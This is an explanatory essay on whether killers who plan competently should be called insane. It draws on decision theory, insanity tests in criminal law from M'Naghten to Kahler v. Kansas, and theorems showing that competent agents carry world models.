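# Competent planning, harmful goals and the charge of insanity

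## The argument and the terms it uses

People often call someone who plans and carries out an atrocity insane. In everyday speech the word suggests that the killer had lost touch with reality, perhaps because he heard voices, mistook strangers for enemies or had no idea what he was doing. A rival view holds that someone who picks a target, gets weapons, hides the plot from the police and brings about the result he intended must understand the world rather well, and that what is abnormal about him is what he wants. Whether that reasoning holds is a question for criminal law, psychiatry, moral philosophy and decision theory. Decision theory studies how an agent (usually a person, but in principle anything that deliberates and acts) should choose when it cannot be sure what its acts will lead to.

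Americans often blame mass shootings on mental illness. In May 2022, after a gunman attacked a school in Uvalde, Texas, the state's governor, Greg Abbott, said that "anybody who shoots someone else has a mental health challenge." Reporters who call psychiatrists after an attack tend to start from the same idea, according to Psychiatric Times' *Are Religious and Political Extremists Crazy?* (2014). In August 2019, after shootings in El Paso and Dayton, 48 percent of registered voters put "a lot" of the blame for mass shootings on mental illness and another 35 percent put "some", according to Morning Consult's *Democrats, Independents Less Likely Than GOP to Blame Mental Illness*. When a December 2024 survey asked likely voters which was more to blame, 41 percent chose mental health and 26 percent chose access to firearms, according to Rasmussen Reports' *41% Blame Mental Health for Mass Shootings*.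 But mental illness is a much wider category than a lost grip on reality, since a depressed person usually knows where he is and what is going on. The polls therefore don't measure how many people think the killers were deluded.

The habit rests partly on the belief that such killers "snapped". *The seven myths of mass murder*, published by Oxford University Press and written by a researcher who has worked on mass murder for 15 years, calls this a myth and says that nearly all mass murderers prepare for days or weeks, and some for months. A near-identical piece in Psychiatric Times adds that the myth assumes anyone who thought about such an act at all would not go through with it.

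The psychiatry professor Norrholm and the forensic psychologist Blotcky draw the rival conclusion in Psychiatric Times' *Most Mass Shooters are Terrorists, Not Mentally Ill* (2022). They write that such plots require "a mind that is lucid", and point to the Las Vegas gunman of 2017, who reportedly kept notes on distance, trajectory and wind. They don't claim this for every case, citing an estimate that about one mass shooter in five has a serious mental illness at the time of the shooting. A psychiatrist who teaches at Bellevue Hospital in New York takes the other side in JTA's *Are Islamic Terrorists Crazy?* (2015). He grants that terrorists are cold and calculating, but says that so are most serial killers "and other psychotic murderers". Both sides accept that the killers plan, but they disagree about what the planning proves and what "insane" means, and everyday words are too loose to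 settle much on either question.

### World models, goals and planners

A world model is an agent's picture of how things are and what each action would lead to. A burglar's world model includes the layout of the house, the owner's working hours and the likely response to an alarm. A final goal is something the agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants only as a means to something else. Opening the window is an instrumental goal for the burglar, so he drops it if he finds the door unlocked.

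Goals and a world model do not produce behaviour without a planner. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, define a planner as a function that takes in a reward function (a numerical statement of how much the agent values each outcome or action) and returns a policy, the rule that determines what the agent does in each situation. The planner contains all of the agent's rationality, biases and errors, so a function that plans badly still counts as a planner. In their paper, "world-model" means the environment itself without the rewards, and a person's false beliefs are among the reasons he plans badly. The argument about insanity needs to separate false beliefs, which belong in the world model, from bad reasoning and weak self-control, which belong in the planner.

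Instrumental competence is skill at choosing and carrying out means to one's goals, whatever they are. Calling an agent competent in this sense does not praise its goals. In *The Superintelligent Will*, a paper on the motives of advanced artificial agents, Bostrom (2012) describes intelligence in nearly the same way, as "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning", and argues that how intelligent an agent is places hardly any limit on what its final goals could be.

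Decision theory puts the parts together in one formula. The expected utility of an action is

EU(a) = Σₛ P(s | a) × U(s)

Here *a* is the action, such as lighting a fire, and *s* is one of the outcomes that might follow. P(s | a) is the probability, between 0 and 1, that the agent gives to outcome *s* if it does *a*. U(s) is the utility of *s*, a number for how strongly the agent prefers that outcome to others. The sign Σ stands for adding up the products of these two numbers over all the outcomes. The probabilities come from the world model and the utilities from the goals. A planner without faults picks the action with the highest total.

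The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the probability of rain is 0.6. She assigns a utility of 5 to staying dry with the umbrella, 0 to getting wet, and 10 to staying dry without it. Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it has 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so she takes it. If the forecast stayed the same but her utilities were 4, 2 and 8, she would rank the outcomes in the same order but leave the umbrella, because leaving it would have an expected utility of 4.4 and taking it 4. She would also leave it if her utilities were the original ones but the probability of rain fell to 0.4, because leaving it would then have an expected utility of 6 and taking it 5. A neighbour who sees her set off without the umbrella cannot tell whether her forecast or her utilities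 changed.

The formula does not limit what an agent may value, so someone with monstrous goals can satisfy it perfectly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) calls the theory a minimal account of rationality that sets aside the question of which desires are appropriate.

### The argument in six steps

In these terms the rival view runs as follows.

1. To call someone insane is to say that his grasp of reality is defective.
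2. Competent planning requires a sound grasp of reality.
3. This actor plans competently.
4. So he is not insane in that sense.
5. Harmful action must come from the world model, the planner or the goals.
6. So the fault lies in the goals.

The conclusion, called the abnormal-goal explanation, is that the agent sees the world accurately and plans well but has a final goal that most people lack or abhor.

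Premise 1 uses one of several meanings of "insane". In 1835 the physician James Cowles Prichard described a "moral insanity" that perverted a person's feelings and inclinations but left his reasoning largely intact and caused no delusions. Such a patient could plan as well as anyone. Criminal courts have their own tests, and the Bellevue psychiatrist treats mass murder as madness in itself. In that last sense, insanity cannot explain why a murderer committed the murders, because the murders are what make him insane.

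The argument depends mostly on premise 2. *The Psychology of Terrorism*, an essay for the Social Science Research Council after the attacks of September 11, 2001, supports this premise with a thought experiment. A terrorist living underground, whose life is in the hands of the few people who share the cause, would not want a comrade who was out of touch with reality. Groups that can organise successful attacks therefore probably consist of people within the normal range of personality. The essay allows that lone bombers and gunmen may be different. In *Superintelligence 9*, a commentator on Bostrom raises the more general doubt that an agent may be able to get what it wants without true beliefs about the world.

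The trial of Shane James, a Texan who killed his parents and four other people in 2023, suggests a narrower reading of the premise. Two experts who testified agreed that he had schizophrenia but disagreed about whether he was sane. He had delusions about "laser masters". According to the state's psychiatrist, he also switched cars during the day to avoid the police, as FOX 7 Austin's *Shane James trial* reported. If both descriptions are right, his beliefs about police procedure were sound even though he was badly wrong about other things. Competent planning would then require true beliefs only about what the plan depends on. On that reading, step 6 no longer follows, because a false belief about something else could still be the agent's reason for acting.

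On premise 5, the usual view among decision theorists is that beliefs and desires together determine what an agent chooses, though the *Decision Theory* entry notes that some dispute this. Some people challenge the premise by attributing actions to the situation. In *Are terrorists insane?*, for example, Houghton (2011) calls the idea that terrorists must be insane "as wrong as it is comforting" and attributes terrorism largely to circumstances. He cites the psychologist Stanley Milgram's experiments, which induced ordinary Americans to give a stranger what they thought were increasingly harsh electric shocks. A defender of premise 5 can answer that a situation affects what people do only by changing their beliefs, what matters most to them at that moment or their self-control. This answer preserves the premise, but it means that when "the fault lies in the goals", the goal may be as ordinary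 as a wish to obey.

### Four rival explanations

Four other explanations compete with the abnormal-goal explanation. The false-belief explanation is that the agent has ordinary final goals but is badly wrong about the facts. The faulty-planning explanation is that the harm comes from poor control or inconsistent choice and serves no stable goal. The ordinary-goal explanation is that the harm comes from common goals, such as status, loyalty or security, which the agent pursues under unusual circumstances or gives unusual weight. The moral-ignorance explanation is that the agent has the physical facts right but cannot grasp that the act is wrong.

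Evidence of careful planning counts mainly against the second of these. Psychologists distinguish emotional aggression, which comes with anger and ignores long-term consequences, from instrumental aggression, which is a means to a further end. The SSRC essay allows that anger may drive the people who do the killing, but describes the aggression of those who plan terrorist acts as mostly instrumental. It says the planners act for a cause and for their comrades, which are ordinary motives in an unusually intense form.

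Norrholm and Blotcky argue that most of the killers were lucid, but their own cases are similarly varied. The man who attacked the Tree of Life synagogue in Pittsburgh in 2018 saw elderly worshippers as a threat, which is at least partly a false belief. The man who shot nine former colleagues at a San Jose railyard in 2021 had a grievance, and a wish for revenge is fairly common. Lucidity by itself does not show that an abnormal goal explains a killing.

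### Anna and Boris

An invented case shows how a false belief and an abnormal goal can produce the same crime. Anna and Boris each plan to burn down the same building, which houses a transmitter. Both score outcomes relative to leaving the building alone, which counts as 0, and subtract 5 for the risk and trouble of burning it down. Anna believes with probability 0.95 that the transmitter will kill 100 of her neighbours, and she values each life at 1. Boris knows that the transmitter is harmless, but he wants the building destroyed for its own sake and values its destruction at 95.

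Anna: EU(burn) = 0.95 × 100 − 5 = 90

Boris: EU(burn) = 95 − 5 = 90

Anna's line is a shortened form of the full sum. If she is right about the transmitter, burning is worth 100 − 5 = 95 to her; if she is wrong, it is worth −5. The expected value is therefore 0.95 × 95 + 0.05 × (−5) = 90. Each person's utilities are measured on their own scale, and the theory supplies no common unit between people, so the matching totals do not mean that the two want the fire equally badly. The example requires only that each prefers burning to not burning.

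Two arsonists with different motives can follow the same plan, down to the brand of petrol and the gap in the guard's rounds. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis* gives a parallel case in which aliens offer a person a million dollars for every paperclip he makes. He and an agent that simply wants paperclips face the same factual question of how to make a lot of them, and it is equally hard for both.

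Now an engineer shows both of them measurements of the transmitter, and Anna's probability drops to 0.01. Burning is now worth 0.01 × 100 − 5 = −4 to her, so she stops. Boris learns nothing new, so burning is still worth 90 to him and he carries on.

Before the engineer came, Anna met premise 3 as fully as Boris did. Her beliefs about the petrol and the guard were accurate, but the one belief that gave her a reason to act on them was false. An investigator who inferred from her skill that she loved destruction would have been wrong.

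### Why the difference matters

Predicting what Anna will do requires knowing what she believes about transmitters. Burning the building is worth more than 0 to her as long as her probability stays above 0.05, so partly persuading her won't stop her if her probability only falls to 0.10, where the fire still scores 5. If the owner dismantles the transmitter, Anna no longer has a reason to start a fire, but Boris still wants the building gone. A cost above 95 would deter either of them, so a locksmith doesn't need to know which one he is trying to keep out. Working out which one it is would be harder, because Armstrong and Mindermann proved that behaviour cannot determine an agent's goals without some assumption about how the agent plans.

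Anna and Boris differ more sharply in what might persuade them. Evidence about the transmitter is worth showing to Anna but not to Boris, who will respond to threats or to the offer of something he wants more. Anna may not respond to evidence either. If her belief is a delusion, a fixed belief that she holds against strong evidence and that psychiatry treats as a symptom of illness, the measurements will not change her mind. A treatment that weakened the belief would then remove her reason for the fire. Boris has no false belief to treat, so a doctor who wanted to stop him would have to change what he values or strengthen his ability to resist acting on it.

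Blame also depends on this difference. Anna thought she was saving a hundred people. Kellogg Insight's *When Do People Label Attackers as Terrorists versus Mentally Ill?* (2018) describes experiments by Noor, Kteily and two colleagues in which participants who thought an attacker was mentally ill favoured milder punishment than those who thought he had political motives. People chose between the labels partly according to their loyalties. The researchers surveyed about 200 people in Britain on the day of the 2016 Brexit referendum, a week after Thomas Mair murdered the pro-Remain MP Jo Cox. While Mair's motive was still unclear, Leave supporters were more likely to call him mentally ill and Remain supporters were more likely to call him a terrorist.

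Juries face the same choice with much more at stake. At the 2026 trial of Lindsay Clancy, who killed her three children in Massachusetts in 2023, nobody disputed that she had been mentally ill. The prosecutor, Jennifer Sprague, argued that Clancy's planning showed she knew right from wrong. According to the prosecution's closing argument, reported in WHDH's *Jury hears closing arguments in Lindsay Clancy trial, begins deliberations*, Clancy had looked up how long her husband's errands would take and added a stop to keep him away longer. Knowing how long an errand takes does not by itself establish that she knew right from wrong. Hindustan Times' *Did Lindsay Clancy ‘choose’ to kill her kids?* reported that the defence relied on a forensic psychiatrist, who testified that she was psychotic and could not control her actions, and on her account of a male voice that told her to kill. One juror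 held out against the others, and Levenson (2026), in *Lindsay Clancy’s holdout juror shows ongoing skepticism of the ‘insanity defense’*, read the split as a sign of continuing doubt about the insanity defence.

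## What the word insane means in criminal law

Premise 1 equates insanity with a defective grasp of reality. Criminal courts have had to define it more precisely, because a defendant the jury finds insane usually goes to a secure hospital instead of prison. In law, insanity is a conclusion about whether someone was responsible for a particular act when he did it. A diagnosis can support that conclusion without settling it, as the experts' disagreement about Shane James showed.

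### The M'Naghten case

Daniel M'Naghten, a woodturner from Glasgow, believed that the Tories, who then governed Britain, were persecuting him and that their spies followed him. He complained to his father, to the head of the Glasgow police and to a member of Parliament, none of whom took him seriously. In London on 20 January 1843, he shot Edward Drummond, private secretary to the prime minister, Sir Robert Peel, in the back. Drummond, whom M'Naghten had probably mistaken for Peel, died five days later.

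Apart from the delusion, M'Naghten seems to have understood his surroundings. He had run a successful business, and his landlady and his anatomy lecturer both testified that he appeared sane. The prosecution accepted that he had delusions but argued that he knew he was committing a crime. According to the House of Lords' *M'Naghten's Case*, the medical witnesses testified that some people with such delusions can still tell right from wrong, but that M'Naghten's delusion had left him unable to do so or to control any act connected with it. They added that the disease could develop quietly for years before causing violence. The prosecution called no doctors, and the jury acquitted him without leaving the courtroom. He spent the rest of his life in asylums.

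The verdict caused an outcry. Queen Victoria, who had survived three attempts on her life since 1840, complained to Peel, and the House of Lords put five general questions about insanity to the country's senior judges. Chief Justice Tindal, who had presided at the trial, answered for all of them except Mr Justice Maule.

The judges' main answer became the M'Naghten rule. Jurors should presume a defendant sane unless the defence clearly proves that he had a "defect of reason, from disease of the mind" when he acted. The defect must have kept him from knowing "the nature and quality of the act he was doing" or, if he did know that, from knowing that it was wrong. For example, a man who cuts a woman's throat believing he is slicing a loaf of bread does not know the nature of his act. The judges left out loss of control, on which M'Naghten's doctors had relied heavily, so a jury that followed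 the rule might well have convicted M'Naghten himself.

### Delusions treated as if they were true

The Lords also asked whether a delusion about the facts excuses a crime that results from it. The judges answered that if a person has a "partial delusion" and is otherwise sane, a court should treat him as if the facts he imagined were real. If he kills a man who he believes is in the act of trying to kill him, he escapes punishment, because real self-defence would have excused him. If he kills a man in revenge for an imagined injury to his character and fortune, he can be punished, because revenge would not excuse the killing even if the injury were real.

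A court that follows this answer in effect takes the defendant's world model as given and judges the choice he made within it. The avenger's delusion explains why he picked that victim, but his willingness to kill over an injury to his reputation is part of his goals, and the judges held him responsible for it. The court must know quite precisely what the defendant believed, since a man who says that people are persecuting him may mean that they are about to stab him or that they are spreading rumours. M'Naghten told a magistrate that the Tories followed him everywhere and had destroyed his peace of mind, which would not have given him the right to shoot the prime minister even if it had been true.

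Anna, who wants to burn down the transmitter building to save her neighbours, would fare little better. The judges told the House of Lords that a person who acts on a delusion to benefit the public is still punishable if she knows she is breaking the law. Treating Anna's belief as true would help her only if the law lets people burn down a building to save lives.

The judges assumed that a person can be deluded on one subject and reason normally about everything else. Maule was more cautious. He thought that only an inability to tell right from wrong should excuse a defendant, and that whether a given delusion involves that inability was a question of physiology, which a court would need evidence to answer.

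### Knowledge, appreciation and control

American states adopted the M'Naghten rule in the 19th century and have altered it ever since. In his dissent in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Kahler v. Kansas* (2020), Justice Stephen Breyer counted seventeen states, along with the federal courts, that use versions of the full rule, and ten states that ask jurors only whether the defendant could know that the act was wrong. Arizona, one of the ten, dropped the words about the nature of the act. The Court pointed out in 2006 that this change makes little difference, because someone who does not know that he is killing a person does not know that he is doing wrong. However, a killer can know exactly what he is doing and still believe that it is right.

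Other courts worried about people who know that an act is wrong but cannot stop themselves. Alabama's supreme court allowed a defence for them in 1887, and lawyers came to call it the irresistible impulse test. Three states now combine it with the M'Naghten rule.

The insanity test in the Model Penal Code, a model statute that the American Law Institute published in 1962, covers both knowledge and control. A defendant is not responsible if, because of mental disease or defect, he lacks substantial capacity either to appreciate the criminality of his conduct or to conform his conduct to the law. A legislature may replace "criminality" with "wrongfulness". "Substantial" means that the incapacity need not be total. "Appreciate" is meant to require more than "know", since a person can recite that killing is wrong without the words meaning much to him. Thirteen states and the District of Columbia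 use versions of this test.

Loss of control has been the least popular part of the insanity test. In 1982 a jury acquitted John Hinckley, who had shot President Ronald Reagan, and many legislatures then narrowed their tests. Congress removed loss of control from the federal defence in 1984. The American Psychiatric Association had warned that nobody could draw a sharp line between an impulse a person cannot resist and one he merely does not resist.

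The code also excludes any abnormality that shows itself only in repeated criminal or antisocial conduct. Many states copied this exclusion, which keeps psychopaths from using the defence. Arizona rules out psychosexual and impulse control disorders, and Oregon rules out personality disorders. Boris, who simply wants the transmitter building gone, could not use the insanity defence under these laws, however unusual his wish is.

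North Dakota's test is much closer to the everyday meaning of "insane". A defendant may be excused if his conduct resulted from a loss or serious distortion of his capacity to recognise reality. New Hampshire has the broadest test in the country, since jurors may acquit if a mental disease caused the conduct.

Until October 2020, Norwegian courts could not punish anyone who was psychotic at the time of the act, and nobody had to show that the psychosis had caused the crime or hidden its wrongness from the offender. Norwegian lawyers call this the medical principle. The trial of Anders Breivik, who killed 77 people in 2011, helped to bring about a reform, after psychiatrists at the trial disagreed about whether he was psychotic. The penal code no longer uses the word "psychotic". It now exempts a person who was not accountable because of a severely deviant state of mind, a severe disturbance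 of consciousness or a severe intellectual disability. Courts must give weight to how far the person's understanding of reality and ability to function had failed, but they still do not require proof that the condition caused the act.

### Legal wrong and moral wrong

The judges of 1843 did not make clear what they meant by "wrong". In one answer they said a deluded person is punishable if he knew he was acting against the law of the land. In another they preferred to ask jurors whether he knew he ought not to do the act, because asking only about the law might lead jurors to think the prosecution had to prove he knew the law.

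The difference between legal and moral wrong matters for people who think God has ordered them to kill. In 1913 Hans Schmidt, a Catholic priest in New York, confessed to killing a young woman whose dismembered body he had thrown into the Hudson River. He claimed that God had told him to sacrifice her. The trial judge told the jurors that "wrong" meant contrary to law, and they convicted him. In *People v. Schmidt* (1915), Judge Benjamin Cardozo of New York's highest court held that this instruction was mistaken. He imagined a loving mother who kills her baby because of an insane delusion that God has appeared to her and ordered it. She knows that the law condemns the killing, so a jury that applied the trial judge's definition would have to convict her. Cardozo thought the jury should be free to find that she did not know the act was wrong.

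He did not mean to excuse everyone with unusual moral views. An anarchist who thinks all government is wrong still has to obey the law, and so does a member of a cult that demands human sacrifice, unless a disease of the mind produced the belief. Schmidt got no new trial. By the time of his appeal, he said that he had made up the divine command and that the woman had died during an illegal abortion.

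*People v. Serravo* (1992) raised the same problem in Colorado. Robert Serravo had stabbed his sleeping wife in the back and told the police that an intruder had done it. She survived, and later found letters in which he wrote about the stabbing. He told psychiatrists that God had instructed him to build a sports complex and to stab her because she stood in the way. The jury found him insane. The Colorado Supreme Court held that "wrong" means morally wrong by society's standards, so a defendant's private morality is no excuse. It also held that a delusion about a divine command can leave a person unable to judge by those standards. This distinction is hard to apply to Serravo, because a man who invents an intruder presumably expects other people to condemn what he did.

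In 1952, an English court instead took "wrong" to mean legally wrong. A man named Windle had killed his wife with an overdose of aspirin and told the police that he supposed they would hang him for it. The court treated this remark as proof that he knew the killing was illegal. Sixteen American states also use the legal meaning, according to the U.S. Supreme Court. Justice Stephen Breyer doubted that the choice of meaning matters much in practice, because most people who know that killing is a crime also know that others think it immoral. Justice Elena Kagan replied for the majority that the two meanings give opposite results for the defendants in dispute, those who know that the law forbids the act but think God has commanded it.

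### Kahler v. Kansas

Karen Kahler filed for divorce in 2009 and moved out with her three children. On Thanksgiving weekend her husband, James, drove to her grandmother's house, where he knew the family was staying. He killed his wife, her grandmother and his two daughters, but let his nine-year-old son run away. He gave himself up the next day.

Kansas is one of five states where mental illness is a defence only if it kept the defendant from forming the intent that the crime requires. Kahler's lawyers argued that severe depression had kept him from forming that intent, but the jury convicted him and imposed the death penalty. On appeal he argued that the Constitution's guarantee of due process requires every state to acquit a defendant whose illness kept him from telling right from wrong.

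The U.S. Supreme Court rejected this by six votes to three. Kagan wrote that no single test of insanity had become so settled that a state could not choose another. She also denied that Kansas had abolished the insanity defence. A defendant there may use evidence of illness to show that he lacked intent and, after a conviction, to seek a lighter sentence or a place in a hospital.

In his dissent, Breyer compared two imaginary prosecutions. In the first, the defendant is so mentally ill that he shoots a person thinking he is a dog. In the second, an equally ill defendant shoots a person because he believes a dog ordered him to. Kansas can convict only the second defendant, since he meant to kill a human being. Breyer saw no moral difference between the two, and added that few people mistake their victims for animals. Mental illness seldom prevents people from intending to kill, but it can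 give them a deluded reason to do so, such as an imagined threat or a command from God.

The justices also disagreed about the older English trials, and this bears on what planning proves. Kagan quoted Chief Justice James Mansfield, who told a jury in 1812 that a man with no power to tell right from wrong "could have no intention at all." If Mansfield was right, evidence of a deliberate plan would defeat nearly every claim of insanity. Breyer answered with the 1724 trial of Edward Arnold, who had shot Lord Onslow in the belief that Onslow had bewitched him. The judge told the jury that Arnold had clearly shot on purpose, but left it to decide whether he could distinguish good from evil. Breyer also remarked that a lion stalks its prey intentionally and commits no crime. Breyer has the stronger case, because the Arnold jury would have had nothing left to decide if intent had been enough to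 convict.

### How well the tests fit premise 1

The table applies six of these tests to three imaginary killers, all of them severely mentally ill.

| Test | Thinks the victim is a dog | Knows that killing is a crime, but thinks it is right because a dog ordered it | Knows that killing is wrong, but cannot stop himself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent only (Kansas) | Defence | No defence | No defence |
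| Knowledge of legal wrong | Defence | No defence | No defence |
| Knowledge of moral wrong | Defence | Defence | No defence |
| Model Penal Code | Defence | Defence if "wrong" means morally wrong | Defence |
| Distorted reality (North Dakota) | Defence | Probably a defence | Probably no defence |
| Psychotic state (Norway before 2020) | Defence if psychotic | Defence if psychotic | Defence if psychotic |

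Premise 1 fits Kansas law best. To be acquitted there because of mental illness, a defendant must have been badly wrong about what he was physically doing, and such a person could hardly have planned to kill a human being. The argument from competent planning to sanity therefore works almost unchanged, but it does so because the state's test excludes nearly all the defendants whom doctors would describe as out of touch with reality.

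The North Dakota test and the present Norwegian wording also concern reality, but they cover more of it. The man who obeys the dog is right about the gun, the victim and the effect of a bullet, but badly wrong about why he should shoot. Premise 1 is true of him. The argument fails at the next step, because a plan to shoot someone can succeed even if the planner has no true beliefs about what dogs can do. Cardozo's imaginary mother is in the same position, because a false belief about God's orders makes the killing seem right to her.

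Insanity tests based on knowledge of wrong could in principle excuse a person who had no false beliefs about physical facts but could not grasp that the act was wrong. This is the moral-ignorance explanation, and whether such a person has a defective grasp of reality depends on what counts as reality. Tests based on control contradict premise 1 outright. Under the Model Penal Code, a defendant can have the facts right, know that the act is wrong and still be insane, because the defect is in his planner.

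None of the six tests treats an abhorrent goal as insanity in itself. New Hampshire's test comes closest, because a disease might cause a crime by changing what a person wants, but the defendant must still have a disease. So the law largely matches the rival view that people who simply want terrible things are sane, even though most courts do not accept premise 1 as a general definition.

### Planning, concealment and flight as evidence

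Prosecutors used evidence of deliberation to rebut claims of insanity long before 1843. When the House of Lords tried Lord Ferrers for murder in 1760, the solicitor general asked whether he had acted with deliberation, whether he had known the consequences, and whether he could distinguish between good and evil. A plan can be much better evidence of deliberation and knowledge of the consequences than of the ability to distinguish between good and evil.

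Where only intent matters, as in Kansas, proof of a plan is nearly decisive. A man who finds out where his family is staying and drives there with a gun can hardly claim that he did not mean to shoot anyone. The exception is a plan based on a delusion. Breyer's first defendant, who believed his neighbour was a dog, could have stalked him carefully for a week without intending to kill a person.

When jurors must decide whether the defendant knew he was breaking the law, concealment and flight usually matter more than preparation. People also prepare carefully for lawful acts, but they have less reason to wipe off fingerprints or avoid the police afterwards. Texas is one of the 16 states where "wrong" means illegal, so the testimony that Shane James switched cars to avoid the police bore directly on whether he was sane. But flight doesn't prove that a defendant knew he was breaking the law.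 A man who believes the police are conspiring against him will run from them whether or not he thinks he has committed a crime, so jurors need to know why he ran.

Openness after a killing is as hard to interpret as hiding it. Windle's remark to the police counted against him. When Andrea Yates called the police after drowning her five children in 2001, Texas prosecutors treated the call as a sign that she knew she had done wrong. If hiding and surrendering both count as proof that a defendant knew the act was wrong, almost anything he does afterwards will count against him.

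Under a test of moral wrong, concealment shows mainly that the defendant expected others to disapprove or interfere. Even a well-informed plan may not show that the defendant thought the act was wrong. James Hadfield, who fired at King George III in 1800, believed that the attack would help to bring about the Second Coming of Christ, and by most accounts he wanted the state to execute him for it. His plan depended on his knowing that shooting at the king was a capital crime. The jury acquitted him after the prosecution conceded that he was deranged.

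Planning seems to weigh most heavily against a claim of lost control, since someone who waits for the right moment is controlling himself at least until then. Lawyers sometimes test such a claim by asking whether the defendant would have acted with a policeman at his elbow. But M'Naghten's doctors described a disease that could grow for years before it became irresistible, and a person with a lasting compulsion might be unable to give up the aim even if he could choose the time and method. This difficulty did not arise under Norway's old rule, because planning could count only as evidence of whether the offender was psychotic. The present wording gives courts another reason to consider planning, since a person who carries out complicated preparations is functioning in at least some respects.

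Lindsay Clancy's trial shows how one piece of planning can bear on several of these questions. Massachusetts uses a version of the Model Penal Code test, so her jury had to consider both whether she understood what she did and whether she could control it. If she did arrange for her husband to stay away longer, she probably expected that he would stop her if he were home, and she was able to wait until he had gone. Neither point establishes that she could have decided not to kill the children.

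## What competent planning proves about an agent's world model

Criminal courts decide case by case how much a plan reveals about a defendant's mind, whereas Premise 2 is the general claim that competent planning requires a sound grasp of reality. Researchers in control theory and artificial intelligence have tried to prove a similar claim, that any agent that reliably achieves its goals must have a world model. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that an agent can do without one, because it can keep sensing the world and reacting to it. For example, a man who crosses a dark room with his hands out can reach the door without knowing where the furniture is.

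### The good regulator theorem

In 1970 Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published a theorem under the title "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". A regulator is anything that keeps a system steady, as a thermostat does a room's temperature. The title nearly states premise 2, but Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) explain in *General agents contain world models* that the proof establishes much less.

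Conant and Ashby showed, under strong assumptions, that a regulator that makes its surroundings as predictable as possible must always respond to the same state with the same action. They counted this fixed rule as a model of the system, but the rule may prescribe the same action for every state. A shut bolt keeps a door closed no matter who pushes, and nothing about the bolt reflects who that is. If the bolt counts as a model of the people outside, then having a model in this sense is no evidence that an agent grasps reality.

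### The environment, the goals and the agent

Richens and his colleagues at Google DeepMind proved a theorem that comes closer to premise 2. Their environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions. Each combination of state, action and possible next state has a transition probability, P. For example, a burglar who is outside a door and forces it might end up inside with a probability of 0.3. The full table of these probabilities describes how the environment works, and a world model is any table that approximates it. The proof assumes that the probabilities never change, that the agent always sees which state it is in, and that it can reach any state from any other.

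The simplest goal is to be in a certain state now, at the next step or eventually. Longer goals combine these in a fixed order, and the number of sub-goals is the depth, n. A goal can also offer alternatives. In an example from the paper, a maintenance robot has to deal with a broken machine, either by making a series of repairs or by finding an engineer and raising the alarm. To do this well, the robot has to choose the alternative more likely to succeed.

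The agent is a policy that takes in a goal and everything that has happened so far, and returns an action. For every goal of depth n or less, its chance of success must be at least (1 − d) times the best chance any policy could have. If the best possible chance is 0.6 and d is 0.1, the agent's chance must be at least 0.54. Richens and colleagues assumed nothing about how the agent was built or trained, and did not require its preferences to be consistent.

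### Reading a world model off an agent's bets

The proof works by offering the agent bets and watching which side it takes. Suppose the agent has to try to force the burglar's door five times, going back outside after each attempt. Its first action commits it to a bet that the door will open either at most k times or more than k times, and it achieves its goal if that bet is correct.

When k is 0, the bet on "at most 0" wins only if the door never opens, which has a probability of about 0.17, so a good agent bets on "more than 0". When k is 1, "at most 1" has a probability of 0.53 and "more than 1" has 0.47, so the agent changes sides. An observer who sees the change at 1 out of 5 gets a rough estimate of 0.2 for the door's probability. With 50 attempts, the best agent changes sides at 15, which gives exactly the true probability of 0.3. The change comes at the median number of successes,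 which is always close to the average.

A less competent agent may switch bets at slightly the wrong number. With 50 attempts, the probability of "at most 14" is 0.447 and that of "more than 14" is 0.553. An agent with a d of 0.2 may take the worse bet here, because 0.447 is more than 80 percent of 0.553. The observer would then estimate the probability at 0.28. Switching at 13 would leave the agent too far short of the best possible result.

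The observer fills in the whole table by repeating this for every combination of state, action and next state. He uses only the agent's choices and never looks inside it, so the information in the table must be somewhere in the agent's policy.

Each attempt takes two sub-goals and the opening action takes one more, so 5 attempts make a goal of depth 11 and 50 attempts make a goal of depth 101. Richens and colleagues proved that the error in each estimated probability satisfies

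error ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − d)) )

The limit on the error shrinks as the agent masters deeper goals and grows as its failure rate rises. These are some values:

| True probability P | Depth n | Failure rate d | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 11 | 0.1 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | 101 | 0.1 | 0.075 |
| 0.5 | 1,001 | 0.9 | 0.071 |
| 0.01 | 101 | 0.1 | 0.015 |
| 0.01 | 22,001 | 0.1 | 0.001 |

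The agent in the third row succeeds only a tenth as often as it could, but because its goals are so long, its choices still contain a fairly accurate world model. Frequent failure at long, difficult plans is therefore poor evidence that an agent misunderstands its surroundings.

The agent may, however, be badly wrong about rare events. In the fourth row, the event happens once in a hundred times, and the possible error is larger than that probability. The chance that such an event never happens in 50 attempts is about 0.6, so "at most k" is the better bet for every k. An agent that believed the event was impossible would therefore place all of these bets correctly. For the error to be guaranteed to be no more than 0.001, a tenth of the true probability, the agent would have to be competent at goals of depth 22,001.

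### The experiment

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure on a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action had at most five possible results. They trained ten agents at each level of experience, from 500 to 10,000 steps of random exploration, and then estimated the transition probabilities from the agents' choices.

For agents with 500 steps of experience and goals of depth 10, the average error was 0.171. With 10,000 steps it fell to 0.066, and increasing the goal depth, up to 600, lowered it to 0.031. For agents with 500 steps, deeper goals only lowered the average error to 0.155, presumably because those agents had learned little to extract. Agents at every level of experience failed completely at some goals, so they did not meet the theorem's condition. The procedure still worked, which suggests that an agent only has to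 be competent on average.

The experiment is weaker evidence for premise 2 than it may seem. The researchers built agents that plan with an explicit world model and hid that model from the procedure. So the results confirm that an outsider can recover a model from an agent's choices, but they don't show that agents without a built-in model develop one as they become competent. The support for that claim comes from the proof.

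### Agents with only immediate goals

The theorem gives no useful limit on the error when n is 1, so Richens and colleagues looked separately at agents whose goals concern only the next state. They proved that such an agent can be optimal without its choices revealing anything about the transition probabilities. Their proof uses an environment in which every action has the same effects. All choices are then equally good, whatever the probabilities are, so an observer learns nothing from what the agent chooses.

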